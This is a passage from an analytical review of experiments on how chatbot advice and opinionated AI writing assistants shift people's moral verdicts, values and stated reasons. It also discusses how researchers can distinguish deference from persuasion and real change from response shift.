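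Reflection does not always make people more focused on themselves. Russo and colleagues report that when Maio and Olson asked students to list reasons why self-transcendence values were or weren't important to them, the students came to rate these values higher. Russo and colleagues suggest that people rarely have to defend values that everyone around them shares, so thinking about the reasons can change how they rate them. The extra thinking in the chatbot groups therefore doesn't fully explain why self-enhancement rose, and the topic probably matters too.

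The best evidence of a lasting change comes from the half-hour intervention that Rahman and colleagues cite. *Convincing Yourself to Care About Others* (Arieli, Grant and Sagiv, 2014) reports three experiments on it with 142 students. According to Russo and colleagues, students read evidence on the benefits of helping, ticked off helpful things they had done, recalled a time when they had helped someone, and then wrote an essay to persuade others that helping matters. A comparison group did similar exercises about personality. The intervention raised the importance students gave to self-transcendence values by 0.53 standard deviations immediately, and a separate experiment found an effect of 0.43 four weeks later. These students had argued for the value themselves and connected it with their own lives, while participants in the AI study had only discussed a stranger's problem.

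Few studies check whether a change in values lasts. In Hirose's experiment, people imagined how they would feel if they lived up to each of their values, then rated their values as more important. Three months later, only their ratings of protecting the environment, social justice and social order were still higher. Apart from this experiment and the one by Arieli and colleagues, none of the studies in the review can show whether the change lasted. The review may also overstate how easily values change, because researchers often don't publish experiments that fail to change them.

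Russo and colleagues think lasting change usually needs repeated influence, but nobody in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues talked to the AI more than once. Many people consult a chatbot every day. A shift that fades within minutes after one conversation might accumulate over a hundred conversations, or it might weaken as people get used to the chatbot.

### When people use the scale differently

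Even if a rating stays changed for months, the value itself may not have moved. In 1976, the organisational change researchers Golembiewski, Billingsley and Yeager distinguished three things a changed answer can mean. Suppose Bilal rates how similar he is to a described person who wants to be a reliable friend. He answers 5 before talking to an AI and 4 afterwards.

- **Alpha change:** reliability matters less to him. The scale means what it did before, and he has moved on it.
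- **Beta change:** reliability matters to him as much as before, but the AI has told him about people who gave up careers to look after a friend. Next to them, he no longer thinks that he deserves a 5.
- **Gamma change:** he now thinks that being reliable includes sticking to his own plans. His second rating answers a different question.

Beta and gamma change are both kinds of *response shift*, a change in how a person understands or uses a scale that can be mistaken for a change in what they are rating. Most research on response shift comes from medicine, where patients rate their own health before and after treatment. *Critical examination of current response shift methods* (Sébille, Lix and colleagues, 2021) uses a definition that also includes a change in a patient's values, because someone who comes to care less about sport may rate the same bad knee less harshly. Researchers studying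 values want to measure that change, so for them only beta and gamma change are errors.

There is no outside standard for checking how much someone cares about reliability. Random assignment helps when response shift comes from filling in the questionnaire repeatedly, because that should affect all groups equally, but not when the chat itself changes how people read the portraits.

Some kinds of response shift can't explain Rahman and colleagues' result. If the chats led people to rate everything higher, personal focus would stay the same, because the increase cancels out in the formula. If everyone spread their ratings further apart by the same factor, an average on the social side would move further towards that side instead of crossing to the other. But the chats may have changed how people read the self-enhancement portraits in particular. Someone who has just discussed a job offer might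 take "success" to mean a decent career instead of fame, and find the portrait more like them.

A finding from the third questionnaire is harder to interpret. People in the chatbot groups had become more alike in how strongly they favoured some values over others. Variation between them in this respect had shrunk, compared with the reading group, by 39% of its starting level. They did not agree more about which values came first. Their priorities may really have become more similar in strength, or they may have become more alike in how much of the scale they used.

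#### Checking whether the portraits still measure the same thing

Researchers can look for response shift with a *measurement-invariance test*. They assume that several portraits reflect the same underlying value, and model each rating like this:

rating = starting level + strength × value + noise

A portrait's strength is how closely its ratings follow the value, and its starting level is the rating people would give if the value were at zero. The test checks whether both stay the same over time. If they do, a change in the value alone can explain the new ratings.

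Suppose ratings of three self-enhancement portraits follow the value equally closely, and their average rises by half a point. If each rating rises by half a point, a real change in the value is a good explanation. If one rises by 1.5 points and the others stay the same, that portrait's starting level has probably changed, which suggests that people now read it differently. If a portrait's rating no longer follows the value at all, people may have redefined what the portrait describes.

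Such tests have found problems with value questionnaires before. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* describes earlier studies of a 21-portrait values questionnaire across European countries. Ratings rose with the strength of a value at about the same rate in every country, but people who held the value equally strongly could give different average ratings depending on their country. A higher average in one country therefore did not necessarily mean that people there cared more about the value.

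The test cannot distinguish a real change in values from a more generous reading of all three portraits after a chat, because all three ratings rise together in both cases. Sébille and colleagues point out that the method assumes people reinterpret only a minority of the questions. It also assumes that most people who reinterpret a question do so in the same direction, but one person may leave a chat with a stricter idea of loyalty and another with a looser one.

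The test also needs many people who have answered the same questions. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, nobody rated the same portrait twice, so researchers would have to compare different people. Only about 17 people in each chatbot group filled in any one form at each stage. Using different forms kept people from copying their earlier answers, but it also makes response shift hard to detect.

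#### Asking people to rate their earlier selves

A simpler method, called a *then-test*, is to ask people after the second questionnaire to rate how they were before the conversation. People presumably use the same standards for this rating and their current one, so the difference should show how far they have really moved.

Bilal's loyalty rating went from 5 to 4. If he now says he was a 5 before the chat, his loyalty seems to have fallen by a point. If he says he was really a 4 all along, the whole drop counts, under this method, as a change in how he uses the scale.

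This assumes he remembers how much he used to care. *Does Recalibration Response Shift Alter Perceived Treatment Effects in Patient-Reported Outcomes*, a study of patients after knee surgery, used the method but warned that its results probably mix new standards with faulty memories, and that no valid method separates the two. *Response shift, recall bias and their effect on measuring change* likewise concluded that recall errors probably affect such ratings by older hospital patients. People may also guess what they used to be like from how they think they must have changed, or exaggerate their progress to justify their effort.

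The then-test has a worse problem when it is used to study AI influence. The trolley experiment by Krügel and colleagues suggested that people can mistake an AI's view for their own earlier one. If Bilal makes this mistake about his values, he will say that he was always a 4. The researcher will then conclude that only his use of the scale changed, when the AI actually changed his values without him noticing.

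A fixed description may be more useful, because it doesn't depend on memory. Medical researchers sometimes ask patients to rate the same imaginary patient before and after treatment. In a study of values, participants could read about a woman who cancels a holiday to help a friend move house, and rate how well the portrait of a reliable friend describes her before and after the chat. Her behaviour doesn't change, so if Bilal rates her lower after the chat, he has probably become stricter about what counts as reliable. If he lowers only his own rating, his loyalty has more likely changed. The comparison assumes that he judges her and himself by the same standards.

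## Finding out whether people followed the reasons or the recommendation

Clara decided to sell her laptop online because the AI told her to, but none of the tests described so far would reveal this. She learned no new facts, and a questionnaire would show that she values loyalty as much as before. Her verdict would be the same if she had weighed the AI's reasons and found them convincing. To tell whether people deferred or were persuaded by the reasons, researchers keep the recommendation the same and vary the rest of the advice.

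Researchers can vary the source, for instance by attributing the same text to a chatbot or to a philosopher. They can vary the adviser's record by letting people see it give good or bad answers beforehand. They can also change the reasons or leave them out. Someone who defers to advisers they respect should follow the philosopher more than the chatbot, and an adviser with a good record more than one with a bad record. Someone who weighs the reasons should follow the same text equally, whatever its source or the adviser's record, but should change their judgment less when the recommendation comes without reasons.

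Landes and colleagues varied all three in experiments with British participants and everyday dilemmas like the one about the laptop.

### Varying the adviser

In the first experiment, 189 people judged six dilemmas after reading advice. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but some participants read that it came from ChatGPT and others that it came from Frederick Shields, "who holds a PhD in philosophy". Each person received only selfish or only altruistic advice. Selfish advice led to answers about 13 points more selfish on the 100-point slider than altruistic advice did. This effect differed by only about 2 points between the two labels.

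With so few people, however, the true difference between the labels could be as large as the effect of the advice itself, though other research makes a large difference less likely. The first ChatGPT trolley experiment also found that naming the chatbot mattered little. *What Should (A)I Do?* (Wolff, 2026) found similar effects of AI and human advice in four studies. In one, participants saw AI and human advice side by side. When the two disagreed, people's decisions depended on what the advice said and how helpful they found it, rather than on who gave it.

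In the second experiment by Landes and colleagues, 490 people first gave a verdict on the laptop or on a dilemma about a used car. They then tested AdviceAI, which they were told was an experimental chatbot, by asking it for advice on problems of their choice. AdviceAI was really GPT-4o, instructed to be either useful or useless. When one person asked what to do about teammates who weren't doing their share, the useless version suggested daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. On a scale from −50 to 50, people rated the quality of the useful version at 38 and the useless one at −33. Everyone then read sensible advice about the original dilemma, supposedly from the same chatbot, and gave a second verdict.

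Selfish advice moved people about 18 points towards the selfish option, whether the chatbot had been useful or useless. Altruistic advice moved them 6 points the other way if the chatbot had been useful and 11 if it had been useless, but this difference could be due to chance. The useless chatbot's last answer raised its average rating to 0.6. People still rated the useful one much higher, at 30.5, but did not follow its advice any more than the useless one's.

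This is evidence against one kind of deference, in which people follow an adviser because they think highly of it. They may instead have weighed the reasons, or deferred to any advice that looked sensible.

### Trusting an adviser and following it

People often say they distrust AI on moral questions. Myers and Everett (*People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, 2025) gave 1,008 people in Britain the same advice on sacrificial dilemmas and attributed it to either a human expert or an AI. People trusted the AI less, were less willing to rely on it for other issues and would have blamed someone more for following it. Even those who agreed with the AI seemed to regard this as a fluke, because they were less confident that they would agree with it next time than people who had agreed with a human.

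Participants in that experiment gave their own verdicts only once, before they saw the advice, so the results show how people regard AI advisers but not how far they follow them. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) examines both in 6,896 people across 12 countries. People generally trusted human advisers more, but still moved their judgments towards the AI's advice. Similarly, in the first experiment by Landes and colleagues, people considered the philosopher more reliable than ChatGPT (57.6 points to 51.1), but did not follow his advice detectably more than ChatGPT's.

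In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, people's general trust in AI did not predict whether its counterarguments reversed their verdicts. They were more likely to reverse a verdict if they had been unsure of it or had found it hard to reach.

People can also like an AI's advice without acting on it. According to *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants preferred talking a decision over with an AI, but neither AI nor human advice changed what they did when the decision had real stakes. Distrust of AI may not last, either. ISPR's *People struggle to distinguish human and AI ethical advice, trust both* (2026) describes Wharton School research in which people's aversion to ethical advice from AI shrank as they saw more of it.

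A trust questionnaire is a poor test for deference. Someone might sincerely say that they would never trust a chatbot on a moral question and still follow its recommendation.

### Removing the reasons

The third experiment by Landes and colleagues tested whether people were weighing the reasons. All 663 participants used the useful version of AdviceAI, which always recommended the selfish option in the end. Some read the same argument as in the earlier experiments. Others read a plain recommendation, followed by a neutral summary of the dilemma to make the text about as long as the argument. The rest read absurd reasons. In the laptop case, these included that a laptop might feel underappreciated if it sold for only $200, and that fortune-telling squirrels favoured the higher price.

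| Reasons for the selfish option | Average change in verdict (100-point scale) |
|---|---|
| Good | 9.9 points more selfish |
| None | 6.9 points more selfish |
| Absurd | 6.9 points more altruistic |

The figure for good reasons is an estimate from the averages in the paper. It did not differ significantly from the figure for no reasons, but absurd reasons moved people in the opposite direction.

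Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to AI after checking whether its advice seems good enough. They think that people who see no obvious problem adopt the recommendation without judging the reasons for themselves, much as someone might skim AI-written code and run it if it looks all right. The researchers find this deference worrying in moral matters, a concern discussed later.

Participants' own accounts did not match how their answers changed. People who read good reasons reported rethinking their answers more than people who read none, but their answers had not shifted detectably further. All three groups were equally likely to say they would have given the same answer without the advice, even though one group's answers had shifted in the opposite direction from the other two.

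### Other explanations for the result

The lack of a significant difference between good reasons and no reasons does not show that they were equally persuasive. The best estimate of the gap is 3 points, but the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from −1 to 7. Good reasons may therefore have added nothing to the plain recommendation or doubled its effect. To show that the two are equally persuasive, researchers would have to decide in advance how large a gap would matter, then rule out gaps of that size or larger. Ruling out a gap of 3 points would take about 900 people per group, four times as many as in this experiment.

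The advice without reasons also contained a reason. It recommended "the choice where you sell the laptop for more money" and repeated that an online buyer might pay $300, which is the main argument for the selfish option. The version with good reasons mostly added ways to spend the extra $100, so both groups read the same main argument.

Landes and colleagues tested only selfish advice because it had moved people further in the second experiment. But people already understand why $300 is better than $200. Reasons might matter more if they included something people had not considered, such as how a broken promise would affect the uncle, or that he could buy the same laptop elsewhere.

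Even a recommendation that gave no reasons could lead people to think of their own. A seller who reads that she should sell online may wonder why, think of a bill she could pay with the money and find that convincing. Her own reason would then have changed her mind, but researchers would count the change as deference. To test for this, they could tell some participants that a coin toss had decided which option the chatbot would recommend. It makes no sense to defer to a coin toss, so if these participants still changed their minds as much as the others, deference would be an unlikely explanation.

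Participants' responses to the absurd reasons show that they did not simply adopt whatever the chatbot recommended. Their verdicts became more altruistic, though they should have stayed the same if people had only stopped deferring to the chatbot. Participants may have assumed that a side with such bad arguments had no good ones, or they may have wanted to show the researchers that they had not fallen for nonsense. Landes and colleagues had not predicted this reversal and advise caution about it.

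People may also become more altruistic just from judging a case a second time. The experiment can't rule this out, because it had no group that judged the dilemma twice without advice. If such a group had also moved 7 points towards the altruistic option, the absurd reasons would have had no effect. The plain recommendation would then have had an effect of 14 points, and good reasons an effect of 17.

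### The same comparison in the bridge dilemma

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl made a similar comparison in *Justification optional* (2026), which first appeared as *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*. They took two of ChatGPT's answers from their earlier trolley experiment, one in favour of pushing the stranger off the bridge and one against. For some participants, they cut the arguments and kept only the advice. They also attributed the advice to either ChatGPT or a moral advisor. The table shows how many of the 1,269 people in the analysis thought it right to push the stranger.

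| Adviser | Advised to push, with argument | Advised to push, no argument | Advised not to push, with argument | Advised not to push, no argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 70% | 77% | 27% | 23% |
| Moral advisor | 75% | 78% | 18% | 19% |

Averaged over both advisers, approval differed by 50 percentage points depending on which side the advice took when it came with an argument, and by about 56 points when it didn't. A rough calculation suggests that the arguments added at most about 3 points. Relative to the size of the effect, this is a far tighter limit than the laptop experiment provides.

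The experiment tested advice both for and against pushing. Everyone saw the question put to ChatGPT, which mentioned saving five people, so even the short advice to push came with its main reason. The question gave less support to the short advice not to push, but that advice still worked about as well as the full version.

As in their first experiment, the researchers analysed only people who could identify the adviser and the advice afterwards. Of these, 681 had read advice to push and 588 had read advice not to. If participants were equally likely to get either, a difference this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. People who received one kind of advice may therefore have been more likely to pass the check, which would make the groups analysed less comparable. This probably can't explain a 50-point gap, but it could obscure the smaller differences between advice with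 and without an argument.

The participants did notice the arguments. On a scale from 0 to 6, they rated the plausibility of ChatGPT's advice at 3.95 with an argument and 3.29 without one, but they didn't follow the advice more often when it came with an argument. Krügel and his colleagues suggest that people find moral dilemmas distressing and welcome any advice as a way out. This explanation fits a choice between one death and five better than a choice about a used laptop.

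The researchers also suspect that people found the advice plausible because they had followed it. Among people who followed advice with an argument, those who thought it came from ChatGPT rated it more plausible (4.31) than those who thought it came from a moral advisor (3.79), although the text was the same. The researchers think that people who followed ChatGPT rated its advice higher to make up for its lack of moral authority. But people who doubt ChatGPT's authority may follow its advice only when they already find it plausible, which would produce the same difference. Random assignment doesn't rule out this explanation, because participants chose whether to follow the advice.

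### Reasons without a recommendation

In these AI experiments, the reasons always came with a recommendation. Older experiments by Stanley and colleagues tested reasons without an adviser. Few people changed a decision they had already made, and opposing reasons led to only slightly more changes than supporting ones. People's first decision predicted their final one much better than the reasons did. They also rated the reasons for their own side more favourably, which partly explains why they rarely changed their decisions.

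Participants in the second and third experiments by Landes and colleagues had also given a verdict before they saw any advice, so they probably resisted the reasons in the same way. A recommendation without reasons still shifted their verdicts. But they answered on a slider, which registers shifts too small to reverse a decision. Across the two groups, one given good reasons and the other none, the average verdict fell from 25.3 to 16.9 after the selfish advice. On this scale 0 is neutral and positive numbers are altruistic, so people on average still favoured the altruistic option.

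Rehren (2020) compared people's moral judgments over time and likewise found changes that were hard to explain as people changing their minds in light of reasons. Longer exposure to arguments may have more effect than the few sentences the AI experiments gave people. *Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition* compares a moral philosophy course, which gives students weeks to work through an argument, with other courses. Its results favour the view that deliberation can change moral judgments.

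### An experiment in which reasons mattered

Venerina and colleagues found that an AI's reasons made a large difference to how 165 participants in Russia judged 18 dilemmas based on the trolley problem. A control group judged the dilemmas alone. The others first heard answers from an AI that gave only its choice, an AI that also gave a reason, or a group of people on a video call. In 12 of the dilemmas, these answers went against what most people consider right.

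The AI was a set of recordings in a synthetic voice, which a researcher played at the right moments. Its reasons were one or two sentences long and appealed to ideas such as minimising harm. The people on the call were actors who always agreed with one another. Participants gave their answer aloud and then wrote it on a private form.

People conformed more to the AI that gave reasons than to the one that gave only answers, by 0.80 standard deviations. They conformed to it almost as much as to the unanimous group. The remaining difference of 0.22 standard deviations was not significant, but with about 40 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

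In the human group, 56% of spoken answers differed from the written ones, so people often agreed aloud while privately keeping their own view. With the AI that gave reasons, only 2.6% differed. Venerina and colleagues take this as a sign that the reasons had changed people's minds. But participants gave their written answers to the same researchers right after speaking, and contradicting oneself may be easier to excuse after pressure from a group than after listening to an AI.

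It is also unclear what the conformity score measures. The score is the distance between a participant's answers and a set of "predicted" answers, and the researchers treat a short distance as high conformity. But they write that the predicted answers came from the control group, whose views the AI was supposed to contradict. If so, a short distance would mean that people had resisted the AI, and the result would be the opposite of the one reported. Interviews with some participants support the researchers' reading. People who had heard answers without reasons described the AI as soulless or not fully trained. Some who had heard reasons thought it knew more about moral norms than they did, and said it had helped them choose.

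If the researchers' reading is right, chance probably doesn't explain why the Russian experiment's result conflicts with that of Landes and colleagues. In the Landes experiment, good reasons added about 0.13 standard deviations to the change in people's verdicts, and at most about 0.3. In the Russian experiment, the effect was probably at least 0.35.

The most likely explanation is that the recommendations in Russia were stranger than those in Britain. Selling to the highest bidder is a common choice, so advice to do it needs no justification. But if a machine recommends something most people find wrong and gives no reason, people may assume it has malfunctioned, especially after it does so 12 times. A short reason could remove that suspicion, and people would then defer as they did in Britain. This would fit the idea that people follow advice when it seems good enough.

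On this account, the reasons reassured people without necessarily persuading them. One of the AI's explanations mentioned the principle of double effect, according to which it can be permissible to cause a harm that one foresees but does not intend. Someone who has never heard of this principle may conclude that the AI is competent in ethics. Venerina and colleagues didn't give any group irrelevant or bad reasons, so they can't tell whether people found the arguments convincing or only thought they sounded learned.

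Other differences could contribute. The Russian participants answered aloud in front of an experimenter, while the British ones moved a slider online. The Russian participants also heard the AI before giving any verdict of their own, when reasons may have more influence. And the AI that gave them reasons spoke for longer, which may have given them more time to think. Landes and colleagues avoided this difference by padding the plain recommendation. Krügel and colleagues did not, but their longer version with reasons still had no advantage.

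### An experiment to settle the disagreement

To find out which explanation is right, researchers could run one experiment that varies both the AI's reasons and how unusual its recommendation is. For each dilemma, the AI would recommend either a verdict that many people share or one that most people reject. It would give no reason, a good reason, or one that sounds impressive but is irrelevant, such as citing the principle of double effect in a dilemma about the price of a laptop. All the texts would be equally long, and people would answer in private.

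| If people mainly... | Common verdict | Verdict most people reject |
|---|---|---|
| Defer unless something seems wrong | All three versions move people equally far | No reason moves people least; good and irrelevant reasons move them equally far |
| Weigh the reasons | Good reasons move people furthest | Good reasons move people furthest |

If the reasons made little difference to either kind of verdict, researchers could next test whether the setting matters. Some participants could listen to a voice and answer aloud, while others read the same words and answer in writing.

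The experiment would also need a group that judges the case again without advice, and another that reads the good reasons without a recommendation. Without the second group, researchers could miss the effect of the reasons if either the reasons or the recommendation would be enough on its own to change people's verdicts. Suppose each alone moves verdicts by 10 points, and the two together also move them by 10. The recommendation would then have the same effect with or without the reasons, so comparing those two conditions would not show that the reasons can change verdicts on their own.

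### Swapping the reasons

A recommendation with no hint of a reason is hard to write. A *reason-swap test* avoids this problem by keeping the recommendation the same and changing the reason given for it. In one version, the AI might advise a seller to keep her promise to her uncle because he is counting on her, and in another, because he will owe her a favour.

Suppose Clara and another seller both care a lot about family and little about personal gain. Clara follows recommendations, while the other seller weighs the reasons. The table shows how their verdicts might change. Positive numbers mean a shift towards selling to the uncle.

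| The AI's advice | Clara | The other seller |
|---|---|---|
| Sell to your uncle, because he is counting on you | +8 | +8 |
| Sell to your uncle, because he will owe you a favour | +8 | +2 |
| Sell online, because the extra money would help your sister with her rent | −8 | −8 |
| Sell online, because you can spend the extra money on yourself | −8 | −2 |

A researcher who used only the first and third pieces of advice could not tell the two sellers apart. Using the other two pieces as well, the researcher could see that one seller responds to the reason. Most people probably respond to both the reason and the recommendation, so an experiment would measure how much the change depends on the recommendation and how much on whether the reason fits the person's values.

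In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) developed materials that could be used for such a test. They measured the values of 121 people with a short version of Schwartz's portrait questionnaire. For each of eight dilemmas, they prepared four replies, pairing each of two recommendations with each of two values. In one example, an AI advises a parent to turn down a promotion, either because being there is how they care for their children or because declining keeps them free for a bigger offer later. Another reply advises taking the promotion because the extra money will help the family. Independent readers had to correctly identify both the recommendation and the value behind it at least 85% of the time.

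Park and colleagues asked participants which of three AI advisers they would rather ask. In 40% of choices, participants picked the adviser that appealed to their own values but recommended the opposite of what those values favoured. They chose it more often than the adviser that shared only their decision or the one that shared both their values and their decision. Reasons therefore matter to people when they choose an adviser. But the study did not measure whether the advice changed anyone's verdict, and research on trust suggests people may follow advisers they would not have chosen. Asking for a verdict before and after each reply would turn the study into a reason-swap test.

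Even when an AI's reason fits someone's values, she may be deferring to the AI rather than following the reason. If the AI talks about family, a seller who cares about family may decide that it shares her values and trust its advice because of that. To test this, researchers could first show some participants an AI that appeals to family in several other cases, and show others an AI that appeals to personal gain. Both AIs would then give the same advice about the laptop. If the seller defers to an AI that seems to share her values, she should follow the advice more closely when it comes from the AI that appealed to family, even when it tells her to keep her promise because her uncle will owe her a favour.

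## Checking whether the justification people give is their real reason

A reason-swap test can show whether an AI's reasons change people's verdicts, but not whether the reasons people give afterwards are the ones that led to their verdicts. Dan still thinks he should sell the laptop to his uncle, but he now talks about trust and integrity, as the AI did. He may have borrowed only the AI's words, or integrity may now affect his verdict. Asking him won't settle which, because people can sincerely give reasons that played no part in their decision.

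### Defending a view one never held

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, used a magic trick to show how easily people give justifications that aren't their real reasons. They asked 160 people walking through a park to rate 12 moral statements from 1 ("completely disagree") to 9 ("completely agree"). About half rated general principles, and the others rated current issues, such as whether governments should be forbidden to monitor email and internet traffic to fight crime and terrorism.

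Participants then turned back to the first page, read some of their answers aloud and explained them. But the slip of paper with the original statements had stuck to the back of the clipboard, uncovering a new set underneath. Two of the statements they read out had been reversed. Someone who had given a 9 to forbidding surveillance now saw that 9 next to a statement in favour of permitting surveillance.

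People noticed 44.4% of the reversed answers about principles and 50.0% of those about current issues, including reversals they only reported noticing afterwards. Of all participants, 69% accepted at least one reversed answer, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. Many of them had not been indifferent, since 31.4% of the reversals of answers at the very ends of the scale also went unnoticed. Psychologists use the term *choice blindness* for this failure to notice that one's choice has changed.

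Some participants may have noticed the change and been too polite to object, which would make them more like Eva than Dan. The experimenter also repeated each altered view back to them as a question, which may have encouraged them to go along with it. But they could easily have said they had misread the statement, and the researchers gave them several chances afterwards to say that something had seemed wrong. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports an exploratory test of whether people accept such swaps because they tend to give in to social demands, and the data did not support this explanation.

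Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried a similar trick with text written by AI. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of chatbot responses and picked the better response in each. Four times, Wu showed them the response they had rejected on the next page, told them they had chosen it and asked why. They failed to point out 91% of the 200 swaps. One participant, comparing explanations of why Lucifer is called the morning star, chose a response that mentioned Venus and the Devil. Shown the other response, the participant praised its "specific and accurate information" about the brightest object in the sky.

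This higher figure is weaker evidence about moral views because the responses were unfamiliar, most people have no settled opinion about such things, and nothing depended on the choice. Language models also classified which explanations counted as noticing the swap. Some workers may have noticed swaps without reporting them. Nine who had not objected to any swap later described the trick in a questionnaire, and some explanations fitted the response the person had really chosen.

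### How much a good explanation proves

When people defended a reversed answer, their arguments can't have produced the original one, yet the arguments sounded normal. Hall and colleagues had three raters guess people's positions from transcripts, without knowing what each person had marked. The guesses matched reversed answers (a correlation of 0.71) at least as well as unaltered ones (0.59).

The result does not show that people usually make up their explanations. Someone who cares about both privacy and safety may mark a preference for privacy, then defend surveillance by appealing to safety. The concern for safety is real, but it did not decide the first answer. The result also challenges Haidt's view that intuitions come first and reasons later. As Hall and colleagues point out, if a gut feeling had produced the original verdict, the reversed statement should have felt wrong.

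Still, a fluent explanation is weak evidence of an operative reason, and an AI can make it weaker. Suppose that integrity really moved half of the people who want to keep a promise, and that 80% of them mention it when asked. Of the other half, only 20% mention it. Then among those who mention integrity, the share whom it really moved is:

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 80%

Now suppose everyone has talked to an AI that keeps bringing up integrity, so that 60% of the second half mention it too. The share falls to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.3), or 57%, barely above the 50% a researcher could have assumed without asking anyone. The explanations may be as sincere and articulate as before, but they no longer help the researcher much in telling the two groups apart.

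### When an AI completes the sentence

An AI can supply reasons without arguing with anyone, by suggesting how a sentence might continue. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of whether this changes people's opinions as well as their texts. The researchers asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others had an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-3, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue that social media is either good or bad. When people paused, the assistant suggested more text, which they could accept word by word or ignore.

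People who wrote with an assistant were about twice as likely as people who wrote alone to argue for the side their assistant favoured. Their answers to a later survey also shifted towards that side, by about 0.2 standard deviations in each direction. Of those whose assistant favoured social media, 45% said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone.

Few people noticed that the assistant was biased. Even among those who probably disagreed with it, only 30% said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable. At the end, Jakesch and colleagues also asked people what they had thought before they started writing. These answers had also shifted towards the assistant's side, by 0.14 standard deviations. As in the trolley experiment by Krügel and colleagues, some people seem to have mistaken their new view for their old one.

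*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (*Science Advances*, March 2026) describes two later experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, with 2,582 participants in total. The topics included the death penalty, standardised testing, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes and, according to the neuroscience news site The Transmitter, genetically modified organisms. When one participant typed "In my view", the assistant supplied both a verdict and a justification by continuing that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment.

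Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that people who used an AI auto-complete assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than people who did not. About three-quarters called the suggestions reasonable and balanced. Warning people about the assistant's bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce its influence.

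Even people who accepted none of the suggestions moved towards the AI's position. This is hard to explain by the kind of person who ignores suggestions. In the earlier experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions, so a group that accepted none should, if anything, lean away from the AI's position.

The assistant also changed people's opinions more than the same kind of suggestions presented as fixed text. Williams-Ceci and colleagues conclude that part of the influence comes from people working the AI's viewpoint into their own writing. That is plausible, but an assistant also fits each suggestion to the sentence someone has just begun, while they are still working out what to say. To isolate the effect of writing, researchers could show everyone the same live suggestions but let only some people use them.

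### How the suggestions become a person's own reasons

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) asked 19 people to write about social media with an opinionated AI assistant, then replayed each session and asked the writers what they had been thinking while they wrote.

Suggestions usually appeared before the writers had finished forming a thought. The writers stopped to read them and asked themselves whether they agreed with the sentence on the screen, rather than what they thought about social media. Many accepted any suggestion they didn't disagree with, then reworded it or added an example from their own lives, but usually kept the idea. One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but wrote about fake news, mental health and harassment instead, because the suggestions "weren't wrong".

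In this way, someone can give a reason that they believe but that did not lead them to their view. The participants who kept the AI's ideas were honest about what they thought. They felt in control because they could reject or change any sentence, but they could not choose which ideas the AI suggested. Even rejected suggestions sometimes influenced what people wrote, because some people argued against them and so covered a topic they might otherwise have left out.

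Bhat and colleagues then analysed 1,291 sessions from the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues. People with an assistant took about 31% of their text from its suggestions but finished only about 7.5% sooner, so reading and judging suggestions seems to have used up most of the time that accepting them saved. When people saw at least one suggestion on a topic, the odds that they wrote about it were about four times as high, and the odds that they wrote about it in their own words were 1.65 times as high.

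Those figures probably exaggerate the AI's influence, because the assistant continued what people had already begun to write. Someone who starts a sentence about loneliness will get suggestions about loneliness. Comparing the two assistants avoids this problem, because people were assigned to them at random. Addiction and distraction were the topic of 18.6% of the critical assistant's suggestions and took up 14.5% of the posts people wrote with it, a larger share than in posts people wrote alone. So the assistants did change which reasons people gave.

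### Approving a text that overstates one's opinion

A justification written with AI may also express more conviction than the person has. In the main experiment of *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, 1,501 British adults each considered three political proposals. For each proposal, they rated their agreement, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph giving their opinion. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote a new paragraph based on the rating, the reasons or the participant's paragraph, and the researchers asked the participants to edit it until it reflected their opinion.

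The writers changed only 23% of the AI's paragraphs, and in 63% of cases they preferred the AI's version to their own. About half of those who preferred it said that it reflected their opinion better. But on 100-point scales, readers who did not know which paragraphs involved AI rated the writers as 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident when they read the AI's versions. These differences were smaller, but still present, when the AI had only rewritten or improved the writer's own paragraph.

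Most participants said they would not want AI to make their political views seem more extreme. But in a follow-up experiment, warning people that AI tends to do this did not reliably change how often they edited or preferred the AI's text.

A person's own paragraph is also an imperfect record of their opinion. Someone who finds writing difficult may sound less sure than they are, so the AI could be correcting an understatement. The gain in apparent confidence was largest for people whose own paragraphs sounded least confident. This fits that explanation, though regression to the mean would also produce some of this pattern. Comparing readers' impressions with the agreement ratings people gave at the start would help show which version was more accurate. Either way, a researcher who wants to know how strongly Dan believes in keeping promises should not judge by text an AI helped him write,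 even if he approved every word.

### Why giving a reason might change the view

Dan's new words may eventually affect his view, even if they had nothing to do with his verdict on the laptop. Wu cites an earlier experiment in which researchers secretly reversed people's answers to political questions, which changed how those people intended to vote. People also come to like an option more after choosing it, and the rejected one less, according to studies summarised in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*.

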